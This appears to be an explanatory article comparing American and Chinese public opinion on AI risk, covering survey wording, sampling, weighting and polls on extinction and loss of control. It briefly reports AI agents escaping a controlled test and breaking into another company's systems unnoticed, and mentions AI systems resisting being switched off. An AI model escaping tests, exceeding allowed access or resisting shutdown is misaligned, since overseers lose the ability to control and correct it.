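# Public opinion on AI risk in the United States and China

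## The two publics and the terms of the comparison

Public opinion on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) differs sharply between the United States and China, whose companies train most of the world's widely used AI models. The polling company Ipsos measures part of this difference in its annual AI Monitor survey. In 2026, 85% of Chinese respondents and 38% of Americans said that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks (Malay Mail, 2026). The average across all 32 countries surveyed was 55%.

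The gap might matter to a leader who is considering holding back AI development because the technology looks dangerous. Holding back would soon bring complaints from companies and some lost growth, and it might give an economic or military lead to a rival government that does not hold back. The benefit, if there is one, is that a disaster never happens, and voters rarely reward leaders for that. So the leader needs a public that will tolerate the drawbacks, and one that already fears AI seems more likely to do so than one that expects AI to shorten hospital queues. On this reasoning, an American president has room to hold back that Xi Jinping, China's leader, does not have.

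That is a lot to infer from one survey question. People's opinions of AI products may have little to do with their opinions about catastrophe, pollsters in China may not reach a representative sample, and leaders may largely ignore polls when national power is at stake.

### Four attitudes that "AI optimism" runs together

News reports of "AI optimism" or "AI anxiety" draw on at least four kinds of survey question, which people can answer in almost any combination.

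The Ipsos figures measure general sentiment, meaning answers to broad questions about AI. Ipsos asks people whether they agree that products and services using AI "have more benefits than drawbacks." Someone can answer that by thinking about a map app. Answers to broad questions also vary considerably with the wording. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys. In the one by Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, people could say they were more excited than concerned about AI, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Only 9% were more excited, while 37% chose "equally both." Depending on the question, AI optimists make up 9% or 38% of Americans.

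A person can worry about specific harms from AI without ever thinking about the end of the world. A typical survey question about such harms is whether AI will lead to more jobs or fewer over the next 20 years. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of data on AI, 64% of Americans expect fewer and 5% expect more. Other questions concern elections, children's schooling or personal relationships.

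Perceived catastrophic risk is how likely or how worrying people find extinction, AI escaping human control, or a comparable disaster. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Roser reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, and he takes the combined 73% as the share who believe there is such a risk. That is probably fair, but a person's level of concern doesn't show how likely they think the risk is. Someone could reasonably be very concerned whether they put the chance of extinction at one in a hundred or one in two.

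The last kind of opinion, and the one a government would most like to know, is support for a policy. In the American data that Stanford HAI collected, for example, 41% said federal regulation of AI will not go far enough and 27% said it will go too far. Policy views depend less on fear than one might expect. One person may want strict rules only because of deepfakes, while another may fear extinction but oppose a slowdown because they think the other country would carry on. Pew Research Center asked Americans in June 2026 how important it is that the United States leads in AI development, and a respondent who fears AI could still answer "very".

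A person can believe that AI has more benefits than drawbacks and still fear that it threatens human survival. Suppose a nurse in Wuhan works at a hospital where a chatbot has shortened the morning queue, and her phone plans her route home. When Ipsos asks whether AI has more benefits than drawbacks, she readily agrees. She has also read that future systems might resist being switched off, which frightens her, so when a different pollster asks about human survival, she answers "very concerned". Her answers are consistent because the first question was about things she uses this year and the second was about machines that nobody has built yet. She would be among the 85% in the Ipsos table, so that figure should not be read as a measure of calm about catastrophe.

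Real respondents also mix their feelings this way, at least in a milder form. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) describes excitement and nervousness about AI as nearly equal worldwide and often present in the same people. In the previous year's survey, which covered 30 countries, 59% said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks and 52% said such products made them nervous, according to Stanford HAI. Those shares total 111%, so at least 11% of respondents must have said both. Nervousness about products is still far from fear of extinction, and only questions about catastrophe can show how many people resemble Ms. Lin.

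### Loss of control and restraint

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways people can no longer correct or stop. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice doesn't meet this definition, because its maker can switch it off. Neither does a criminal's use of AI to write malware, because the criminal still directs the AI.

Experts' definitions are similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes a longer version, in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without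 supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that people could also cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, reviewed definitions of loss of control and found no consensus. Some writers think it requires an AI more intelligent than humans, while others think a sufficiently capable one is enough. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not clearly require the loss to be irreversible. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader still and would include a system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended. Stix and colleagues propose sorting cases by how much harm they do and how hard they are to interrupt. "Deviation" is harm that people can contain fairly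 easily. "Bounded" loss of control is great damage that people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, with human extinction as the example. The definition used here excludes deviation.

Poll respondents do not share a set of definitions for AI risks, so the same answer can reflect different worries. Two people might both say they worry about AI "getting out of control" when one is picturing a driverless taxi crashing and the other is picturing human extinction.

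Restraint here means a government's choice to slow, limit or halt some AI development, alone or by agreement with a rival. Examples include a cap on the computing power a company may use to train one model and a moratorium on systems that design their own successors. The term excludes a company's voluntary pause and much ordinary regulation. The Star's *Where are China’s AI doomers?* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, reports that Beijing has ordered AI companies to block politically sensitive content and to keep users from growing dependent on AI companions. Those orders change what the products do but need not slow the development of more powerful ones, so a respondent who favors "more regulation" does not necessarily favor restraint.

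The risk of restraint also depends on whether the rival joins in. A government that stops alone risks falling behind. An agreement reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, because the other side may cheat. Leaders will therefore learn less than they might expect from a survey question that doesn't mention the rival.

### How a sample stands in for a country

National surveys usually question one thousand to a few thousand people, so the results depend heavily on how the pollster found them. In a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random, usually from a list of addresses or telephone numbers that covers nearly everyone, and every member of the population has a known chance of selection. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to answer surveys, usually online and for a reward, so nobody knows what chance a given citizen had of being in it.

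Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) checked three probability samples and three opt-in samples of Americans against 28 facts known from high-quality government data, such as voter turnout and employment. The probability samples were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Some errors were much larger. For example, the opt-in samples overstated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 points. Opt-in samples can also mismeasure opinions. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew found 3% on its probability-based panel.

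A randomly selected sample can still be unrepresentative, because many of the people selected never reply, and those who do reply differ from the rest. College graduates, for example, are more likely to answer surveys. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, which means counting some respondents more and others less until the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. Weighting changes how much each answer counts toward the total, but not the answer itself (American Association for Public Opinion Research, *Weighting*, 2023).

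Suppose a pollster interviews 1,000 adults in a country where 40% have a degree. Graduates reply more often, so the sample contains 600 graduates and 400 others. Of the graduates, 420 (70%) say AI does more good than harm. Of the others, 160 (40%) do. The raw result is 580 out of 1,000, or 58%. To restore the true proportions, each graduate counts as two thirds of a person and everyone else as one and a half:

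(420 × 2/3 + 160 × 3/2) / 1,000 = (280 + 240) / 1,000 = 52%

Six points of optimism came purely from who picked up the phone.

The margin of error measures the uncertainty that comes from interviewing a sample instead of everyone. For a simple random sample of n people, a share p has a 95% margin of about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.52 and n = 1,000, the margin is 3.1 points, so the true share probably lies between 49% and 55%, and the pollster cannot safely report a majority. "95%" means that if the pollster repeated the survey many times, about 95 in 100 such ranges would contain the true value. Weighting usually widens the margin somewhat, and the margin is much larger for small subgroups. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) gives 6.9 points for a subgroup of 200.

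The margin of error covers only the chance error that comes from sampling. Polls also contain error because the list leaves some people out, some people refuse to take part, and others misunderstand the question or misreport their views. Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) puts the total error at about double the published margin. The margin does not apply to opt-in panels. Pollsters who use these panels sometimes publish a "credibility interval", which looks the same but depends on assumptions that AAPOR warns may be hard to validate.

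Weighting also can't correct for enthusiasm for technology, because no census records it, and this is the limitation that matters most in surveys about technology. Suppose the 400 people without degrees in the example came through an advertisement in a shopping app and like AI more than other people without degrees do. Of those 400, 40% are positive about AI, compared with only 25% of people without degrees nationally. The true national figure is then 43%, but the weighted poll result is still 52%, even though the pollster weighted education correctly.

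The gap between the two publics is large compared with errors of this size. The Ipsos figures are 47 points apart. If a survey overstated Chinese optimism by 16 points, the size of Pew's food-stamp error, and understated American optimism by the same amount, the gap would still be 15 points. This is only a rough guide, since Pew measured those errors in the United States, and it does not show whether people gave their honest opinions.

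### Two hypotheses about leaders

Even a perfect measurement of public opinion in both countries would not show how leaders respond to it. One hypothesis is that public worry about AI gives leaders room to limit it, and optimism removes that room. A leader considering a limit guesses how people at home will react to its drawbacks, then proceeds or drops the idea. If this is right, an American government could slow development without losing too much political support, while a Chinese government that did so would disappoint a public that expects AI to make life better. The hypothesis requires that people fear catastrophe or support limits, and do not merely dislike chatbots. The worry must also matter enough to people that they would judge a leader by it, and the leader must know about it.

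The opposing hypothesis is that leaders act largely independently of public opinion. On this view, security officials, company executives and the leader's own reading of the rival shape decisions about a strategic technology, while the public holds loose opinions on a subject it seldom thinks about. An American government could then race ahead despite a worried public, and a Chinese one could hold back despite an enthusiastic public, without much trouble in either case. Xi offered weak evidence for this when he told Communist Party leaders that AI must not "spiral out of control", as The Star reports, although the public was not visibly pressing him to say so. The remark committed him to nothing, and the article places it among official worries about jobs, mental health and the Party's hold on power, so he may not have been referring to runaway machines.

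Comparing opinion with policy is not enough to distinguish the hypotheses, because leaders can also influence the public. Chinese officials promote AI as an engine of growth, and The Star reports that censors have removed posts about crashes involving autonomous driving. Under those conditions, the public would be optimistic and the government would favor rapid development whether or not the government cared about public opinion. Cases where opinion and policy conflict are more useful. If a leader defies the public on AI and suffers no consequences, that favors the view that policy is independent of mass opinion. Evidence that opinion sets the limits would be a leader retreating from a policy he evidently wanted because the public objected. The answer may differ between the United States and China.

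## How far Chinese and American views of AI differ

The Ipsos AI Monitor polled people in 32 countries in March and April 2026. Besides answering a question about AI's benefits and drawbacks, respondents said whether AI products make them excited, whether those products make them nervous, and what they expect AI to do to their country's economy.

| Share who agree | China | United States | Difference (points) |
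|---|---|---|---|
| AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | 85% | 38% | +47 |
| AI products and services make me excited | 83% | 33% | +50 |
| AI products and services make me nervous | 40% | 64% | −24 |
| AI will make my country's economy better | 77% | 24% | +53 |

The gap in nervousness is about half the size of the other three. Chinese respondents are far more hopeful about AI than Americans, but two in five say AI products make them nervous.

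Americans are pessimistic about AI even compared with people in other worried countries. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that Americans were the most likely of all 32 publics to think AI would make their economy worse. Pew, which uses random samples, also found little optimism about the economy. In 2024, 21% of US adults told Pew that AI would have a positive effect on it over the next 20 years, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), the opinion chapter of the AI Index. Expectations varied by area, with 44% in the same survey expecting a positive effect on medical care and only 9% on elections.

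China and the United States are both near the extremes of opinion on AI, though other countries hold similar views. Ipsos groups the United States with Canada, Australia and Great Britain, which are all more nervous and less excited about AI than most of the world. Indonesia matched China's high excitement in 2025. China is further from the middle than the United States: on benefits and drawbacks, it is 30 points above the 32-country average, while the United States is 17 points below.

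The gap dates back to at least 2022, when 78% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans told Ipsos that AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, a difference of 43 points. Ipsos' trend columns have no Chinese figure for some later years, but a Stanford HAI chapter reports that China's figure rose nine points from 2022 to 2025, which implies 87%. A footnote explains that Ipsos supplied the 2025 Chinese data, although they may not appear in its published reports. The 2026 figure of 85% is slightly lower, but the difference is too small to mean much.

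Over the whole period, the Chinese figure rose by seven points and the American one by three. The Chinese rise in the three years to 2025 was not unusual, since Germany gained twelve points and France ten in the same years, both from much lower starting points. Whatever made the Chinese so positive about AI had mostly taken effect by 2022.

### What other surveys find

The gap was wider in a poll by Gallup and Microsoft, which asked a more specific question. Gallup interviewed at least 1,000 people in each of 37 countries and released the results in September 2026. Cave reports in *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* that more than 90% of those polled in China said AI would mostly make daily life better. In the United States, 36% saw AI as mostly helpful.

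That American figure varies by only four points across three polls with different wordings and sampling methods, as long as people must choose between good and bad. Ipsos found 38% and Gallup found 36%. Roser reports that Quinnipiac, which telephoned randomly generated numbers in March 2026, found that 34% expected AI to do more good than harm and 55% expected more harm than good. If survey error explains much of the gap between the two countries, the error is probably in the Chinese figures.

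In surveys, the Chinese and American publics also differ in how much they use and trust AI. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries about AI at work. Zilan Qian reports in an essay for the magazine Asterisk that 73% of Chinese respondents were willing to trust AI's output and share information with it at work, and 88% used it intentionally. Both American figures were close to 50%. The survey was online, and Stanford HAI warns that such samples can contain too many young, urban and educated people in emerging economies. The differences between countries remain after controlling for age and education, according to the study, but such controls, like weighting, cannot correct for enthusiasm for technology.

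The difference in use is smaller outside the workplace. A Morgan Stanley survey found that 80% of Chinese and 54% of American respondents use AI at least once a week, according to a CNN report that the Slovenian outlet 24ur relayed in *Zakaj Kitajsko manj skrbi distopija umetne inteligence kot ZDA?*.

Perhaps Americans would calm down if they used AI as often as the Chinese do. Gallup's American data allow a rough check. Among Americans who use AI daily, 68% were worried about it, compared with 80% of less frequent users and 74% of people who had never tried it. Daily users make up 23% of the population and people who have never tried AI 32%, which leaves 45% in between. Overall worry is then about

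0.23 × 68 + 0.45 × 80 + 0.32 × 74 ≈ 75%

If every American became a daily user and took on the attitudes of today's daily users, worry about AI would fall seven points, to 68%. Even that drop overstates the effect of using AI, since some people use it daily because they aren't worried about it. Familiarity might explain a small part of the difference between the countries, but most of it must have other causes.

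In July and August 2025, the opinion research firm GlobeScan surveyed 31,960 people online in 33 markets and asked them to rate "the dangers of artificial intelligence" as a global problem. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* gives the answers of Generation Z respondents. Forty percent of those in the United States called the dangers "very serious", compared with 13% in China. The American share tied with India's for the highest in the ranking.

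The sample averages about 970 people per market, and Generation Z is only part of each. If it made up a quarter, each national figure would come from about 240 people, with a margin of error of about six points even under random sampling. That error is much too small to explain the 27-point gap between the United States and China, but the order of countries within a few points of each other means little. The wording also doesn't show which dangers people had in mind.

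### Why Chinese estimates run from 69% to over 90%

The lowest estimate of Chinese optimism comes from Xinhua, China's official state news agency. Its short video *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (September 2026) reported that 69% of Chinese people think AI's benefits outweigh its risks. Xinhua attributed the figure to "a recent survey" and gave no pollster, date, sample size or question. The figure matches neither the Ipsos result nor Gallup's, and its source remains untraced. It therefore deserves less weight than either, although it is hard to see why Xinhua would choose a low figure for a video about optimism.

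The three surveys' figures of 69%, 85% and over 90% could all be roughly right, because the surveys seem to have asked about different things. Gallup asked about daily life, where AI mostly means convenience. Ipsos asked about products and services, which are nearly as concrete. Xinhua's figure is based on a comparison of benefits with "risks", a word that tends to make people think about things that have not happened yet.

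The answer options may matter just as much, because a middle answer draws people away from the positive one. In the United States, the positive share falls from 38% in Ipsos' survey to 9% in Pew's, a drop of about three quarters, although the two questions also differ in other ways. In China, a drop from 85% to 69% would mean losing fewer than one in five of the positive answers. Xinhua did not publish its question, so it is unclear whether its survey offered a middle answer.

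Pollsters also differ in whom they count. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) describes Gallup's daily-life results as shares of adults who are aware of AI. Leaving out people who have never heard of AI makes the positive share higher than it would be among all adults. In China this probably makes little difference. *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?* (Wei, 2026) describes a Chinese survey of more than 7,000 people in which over 96% knew of AI. If 92% of aware adults are positive and 96% of adults are aware, the positive share of all adults is still 88%. The correction would be larger if that survey, too, had missed the people least likely to have heard of AI, a question that applies to Chinese samples generally.

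The gap between Chinese and American views is large whichever Chinese figure is used. Even Xinhua's 69% is 31 points above the highest American figure, which comes from Ipsos. Roughly two thirds to nine tenths of Chinese respondents are positive about AI when they have to take a side, compared with slightly more than a third of Americans.

### American opinion since 2021

Pew has the longest American series on how people feel about AI, asking whether they are more concerned or more excited. In November 2021, the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one. Roser shows that by June 2026 the ratio was more than five to one, with 52% more concerned and 9% more excited.

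Some of that shift may come from a change in wording. In 2021 Pew first defined "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognizing speech or pictures as examples. These fairly harmless uses could have put people more at ease than the term "artificial intelligence" does now without a definition. Pew still treats the results as one trend, and the change looks too large for the definition alone to explain.

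The Pew series seems to contradict Ipsos, whose American figure rose by three points between 2022 and 2026. Pew's random sampling makes it the better guide to American opinion, and three points on the Ipsos question could easily be noise. But the results could also both be right, because a person may find chatbots more useful than four years ago and also be more alarmed at where they are heading. That person would move toward "benefits" on the Ipsos question about benefits and drawbacks, and toward "concerned" on Pew's. If so, the Ipsos question is a poor measure of growing alarm, and alarm could also grow in China with little change in the Ipsos figure.

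Like Pew, other surveys using random samples have found that few Americans are enthusiastic about AI. Gallup and Bentley University surveyed 3,270 adults in May 2026, and again only 9% chose the positive answer rather than the negative or middle one. In October, an Ipsos poll for ABC News and The Washington Post found that 17% thought AI was "extremely bad" for society and 2% thought it was "extremely good".

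Democrats and Republicans differ little. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, and only about one in ten in each party were more excited. Pew titled its report "Democrats are now more worried than Republicans", so Democrats' greater concern appears to be recent. The seven-point gap is probably more than chance in a sample of 3,488, but it is small compared with most partisan divides in American politics and with the gap between Americans and Chinese.

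Differences by age are harder to judge, because much of the evidence comes from polls that question only young people. Wei collects several of these. In a 2025 Harvard poll, 59% of Americans aged 18 to 29 saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. Gallup found that 48% of Generation Z workers thought the risks of AI in the workplace outweighed the benefits, up 11 points in a year. According to Stanford HAI, 62% of adults under 30 had heard "a lot" about AI in 2025, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. These findings don't show that young Americans worry more than their parents do, but worry is common in the age group that has heard the most about AI, so it is unlikely to be limited to older people who haven't caught up with the technology.

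### Excitement and worry are separate scales

Many people in China are both excited and nervous about AI. In the Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said they were excited and 40% said they were nervous. These shares add up to 123%, so at least 23% of respondents must have said both, which is more than half of those who said they were nervous.

The American shares add up to 97%, so the excited and the nervous could be two separate groups, or many people could be both. The many Americans who answered "equally both" to Pew suggest that the groups overlap a good deal. Gallup's results also suggest mixed feelings worldwide. On average across its 37 countries, 72% of respondents felt curious, happy or excited about AI and 41% felt worried, sad or angry, so some must have felt both.

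Countries, too, can score high or low on both excitement and nervousness. Stanford HAI notes that the two do not align closely across countries. In India, nervousness rose 14 points between 2024 and 2025, while excitement rose two. Ipsos ranks Indonesia with China among the most excited countries, but 39% of young Indonesians told GlobeScan that AI's dangers are very serious, one point fewer than young Americans. Among young Italians the share was 13%, the same as among young Chinese, although Ipsos finds little excitement about AI in most of Europe. One cannot infer from China's excitement that its people see little danger. That claim needs separate evidence, such as GlobeScan's finding on young Chinese.

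For a leader considering restraint, public worry is more relevant than excitement, and the two countries differ less on it. The gap is 24 points on the Ipsos question about nervousness and 27 on GlobeScan's question about danger, compared with about 50 on excitement. These gaps are still large, but they are compatible with a sizable worried minority in China, which the headline figures on optimism do not show.

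People can also report low worry for different reasons. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told CNN that many Chinese firmly believe the government will step in if anything goes seriously wrong. People who believe this might see considerable danger in AI and still report little nervousness. Their calm would depend on the government appearing to be in control, so the announcement of new limits on AI might reassure them.

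### Who expects to lose a job

Chinese respondents are usually more optimistic about AI than Americans, but Chinese workers are more likely to expect it to replace their jobs. In the 2026 Ipsos data, 52% of Chinese workers expected AI to replace their current job within five years, compared with 25% of American workers. Yet 55% of Chinese respondents expected AI to improve the job market.

Americans tend toward the opposite combination. Most are pessimistic about AI's effect on the job market, but Ipsos finds that American workers are less likely than workers worldwide to think AI will replace them personally.

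The Chinese answers look contradictory, but one possible explanation is that about half the population expects to suffer and the other half expects to gain. The two shares, 52% and 55%, add up to 107%, so if both described the same group, as few as 7% would need to hold both views. The groups are not quite the same, because only people with jobs answered the question about replacement.

Alternatively, many people may hold both views and see no conflict. A bookkeeper in Chengdu, for example, might expect software to take over her ledgers by 2030. But she has already seen mobile payments eliminate some jobs and delivery apps create others, so she assumes she will find other work, perhaps with better pay. She would tell Ipsos that AI will replace her job and also that the job market will improve. Her first answer is a forecast about her current job, and she may not be especially afraid of losing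 it.

The difference between a forecast and a fear helps with another puzzle. Surveys of Chinese worry about jobs give wildly different results:

- University College London's survey of China found that under 10% feared for job openings.
- In the survey of more than 7,000 people that Wei describes, 39% were concerned about AI displacing jobs in 2025, down from 60.5% before.
- Qian cites a survey in which 49% believed AI would replace jobs.
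- Ipsos found 52% of workers expecting AI to replace their own.

Part of the spread arises because the two highest figures measure what people expect, while the two lowest measure what they worry about. The London finding is also consistent with the 55% who expect a better job market, since "job openings" refers to the supply of work in general and has little to do with whether a person keeps their current job.

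The figures of under 10% and 39% are harder to reconcile, because both describe worry. The form of the question could explain the gap, since far fewer people will mention jobs if they have to name their main worry than if they can tick every worry on a list. Without both questionnaires to compare, this is a guess. But half of Chinese workers expect AI to take over what they do, so the London figure is not proof that nine in ten Chinese feel secure about work. The drop from 60.5% to 39% may well reflect a change in the question or the sample, because attitudes rarely move 21 points in a year.

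The most common worry in Wei's survey, named by 46% of respondents, was that people who overuse AI will weaken their own abilities. In a 2025 Elon University poll, reported by Stanford HAI, 53% of US adults expected AI to harm people's ability to reflect on their own thinking by 2035, and 48% expected harm to decision-making and problem-solving. The questions differ too much to rank the countries, but on this point the two publics seem to share a worry.

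### Does Chinese enthusiasm contain fear of being left behind?

Qian argues that foreigners misread the Chinese figures because enthusiasm and fear can produce the same answers. She starts with the market reforms of the 1990s. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million workers in state companies had lost their jobs, with the heaviest losses in the industrial northeast. Many also lost the housing, medical care, pensions and schools that their work units had provided. During the same decade, the economy of the Pearl River Delta in the south grew almost eightfold.

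Officials described the upheaval as inevitable, and many people came to blame those left behind for being lazy or unskilled. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, the belief that each new opportunity may be the final one and that whoever misses it will get no help. Qian's examples of such opportunities include learning English around 2000 and, later, learning to code. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. In 2026 retirees and housewives queued outside technology companies to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent, on their phones, despite official warnings about its security.

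If this is right, a Chinese respondent might say that AI has more benefits than drawbacks in the same way that a parent says English lessons are beneficial. Her answer would mean that she thinks AI is important and unavoidable, but not necessarily that she likes it. Qian points out that questions about benefits, trust and acceptance cannot distinguish this view from liking AI. In the survey she cites, 95% were willing to accept AI although 49% believed it would replace jobs. She also suggests that people may judge AI as they were taught to judge the layoffs, as something the nation needed even though it hurt individuals.

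Some of her claims fit the other data well. At least 23% of Chinese respondents were both excited and nervous about AI, and Chinese workers were twice as likely as Americans to expect AI to replace them. She is also right that heavy use is weak evidence of enthusiasm, since 68% of daily users in the United States are worried about the technology.

Other results fit less well. Qian's criticism applies to the question about benefits, but Ipsos also asked whether AI products make people excited, and 83% of Chinese respondents said yes. People who adopt AI reluctantly have no obvious reason to say it excites them, unless they feel they ought to. The surgery comparison also implies that people expect the nation to gain while they themselves suffer, yet many Chinese respondents expect to benefit personally. More than 90% told Gallup that AI would improve daily life, and in the 2025 Ipsos survey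 78% expected AI to save them time, against 56% worldwide.

Some of China's neighbors are also enthusiastic about AI. Vietnam, like China, was above 90% in Gallup's survey, and Indonesians are about as excited as the Chinese in the Ipsos data. Neither country went through the Chinese layoffs. Edward Lim, who runs a start-up program in Vietnam, attributed the mood there partly to wages that are still low enough for workers to compete with AI. So high enthusiasm doesn't require the history that Qian describes, even if that history has shaped Chinese enthusiasm.

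Her argument is probably strongest as a claim about part of the Chinese public. She accepts that many people, especially those who prospered in the 1990s, are sincerely enthusiastic. If the layoffs still affect attitudes, people in Liaoning who are old enough to remember them should be more likely to both accept and dread AI than people of the same age in Guangdong, where the factories were hiring. Testing this would require data by province and age, because national totals cannot show the difference. Asking people directly whether they would still want to learn AI tools if nobody else were using them would help even more.

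Whether Chinese people embrace AI because they enjoy it or because they fear falling behind would affect how they respond to limits on it. People who enjoy AI lose something when the government slows it down, but those who fear others getting ahead lose much less if everyone has to slow down. They might even be relieved, provided they believed that Americans had slowed down too.

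## What each public thinks about AI escaping human control

Some Americans expect AI to benefit them and still fear an AI catastrophe. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey that asked the same people about both. It found that 34% expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Those shares add up to 107%, so at least 7% of respondents, about a fifth of the optimists, gave both answers. The true overlap is almost certainly larger, because it could be as low as 7% only if every pessimist and every undecided person were concerned.

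A weaker version of the argument may still be right. If people who like AI fear it less on average, a country with many enthusiasts should have fewer worried people. But that tendency doesn't show how many Chinese people are worried, and pollsters have asked them far fewer questions about catastrophe than they have asked Americans.

### From 73% to 17%, depending on the answer

In 2026, several polls asked Americans about extinction from AI. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. *Poll* (The Blaze, 2026) reports an online survey of 2,064 adults for the news outlet Politico. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH) covers the October poll by Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post.

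| Answer | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% | The Blaze |
| At least a significant risk that AI will destroy humanity | 37% | The Blaze |
| High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% | The Pulse of NH |
| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% | Jain |
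| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | The Blaze |

Fewer people choose answers that commit them to a stronger view. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* repeats the figure from Politico's headline, but about two fifths of that 63% see only a moderate risk.

Quinnipiac's question is even easier to agree with, because it asks about concern instead of likelihood. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median 5% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. A researcher who gave that answer would not have told The Argument that extinction is likely, but few people who see a 5% chance of such an outcome would call themselves unconcerned.

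The Quinnipiac figure is the better measure of how many Americans take the possibility of extinction from AI seriously, while Jain's is a rough measure of how many expect it to happen. The two figures are 46 points apart, so although the samples and dates differ, close to half of Americans seem to worry about extinction from AI without thinking it likely.

Answers also depend on whether the question sets a time limit. In 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 American adults how likely AI was to cause extinction, and 44% said it was "very likely" (17%) or "somewhat likely" (27%). The research organization Rethink Priorities then asked about extinction within the next 10 or 50 years and got lower estimates, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* (2024). Someone who expects AI to cause extinction around 2100 could truthfully answer "likely" to YouGov and "unlikely" to Rethink Priorities.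 Quinnipiac set no time limit either, so its 73% doesn't show that people expect the danger soon.

Naming AI in the question may also raise the figure. In one survey, YouGov found 41% of Americans concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports concern about AI at 61% among liberals and 44% among conservatives. Because AI is a technology, concern about AI alone should be no more common than concern about any technology. Either opinion changed between the two surveys, or the word "AI" reminds people of a fear they don't think of when asked about "a technology".

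### Fears that people name only when prompted

Many people who say they fear AI when a pollster asks about it fear other things more. When YouGov asked 20,810 Americans in 2023, 46% were concerned that AI would end the human race, but in a follow-up poll at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. Rethink Priorities' respondents ranked AI last among such causes. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) could miss some people's fear of AI because it let them choose at most three likely causes of extinction. Nuclear war got 55%, climate change 34% and a pandemic 26%. Someone who chose those three could not also choose AI, even if they feared it.

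Few voters treat AI as a leading issue, even among those who think it is likely to cause human extinction. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, while only about 2% thought it was likely and included AI.

Some people who fear extinction may also be thinking of misuse rather than loss of control. When Quinnipiac asked people which danger concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The 52% may well worry about agents too, but less. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) asked about each danger separately and found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and even more worry about people using AI to do harm.

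An Associated Press-NORC poll asked about control most directly. About eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). This is weak evidence of fear, since the question included no trade-off and hardly anyone favors AI that is out of control. About as many said the same about protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the AP that he worried most about people losing jobs to AI, including his own. He also brought up the film "Terminator", in which robots kill everybody, and said he didn't know how AI would turn out.

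### Did the break-ins of 2026 move American opinion?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and broken into another company's systems, at first without either company's knowledge. If real incidents change public opinion on loss of control, this one should have changed it.

General sentiment barely moved. In March, Roser notes, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53% did. Reuters and Ipsos found a small rise. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 36% said in August that AI was having a negative impact on society, and 39% said so in September, the highest share since the question began in March. The September sample had 1,277 people. If the August sample was the same size and both were random, the 95% margin of error on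 the change is

1.96 × √(0.39 × 0.61/1,277 + 0.36 × 0.64/1,277) ≈ 3.8 points

A three-point rise could easily be chance.

Fear of extinction has grown more clearly, but it began growing before the break-in. In YouGov's polling, the share of Americans concerned that AI would end the human race fell from 46% in 2023 to 36% in late 2024, MarketingProfs reports. YouGov found it rising again later in 2025. Between 2023 and 2026, it rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives.

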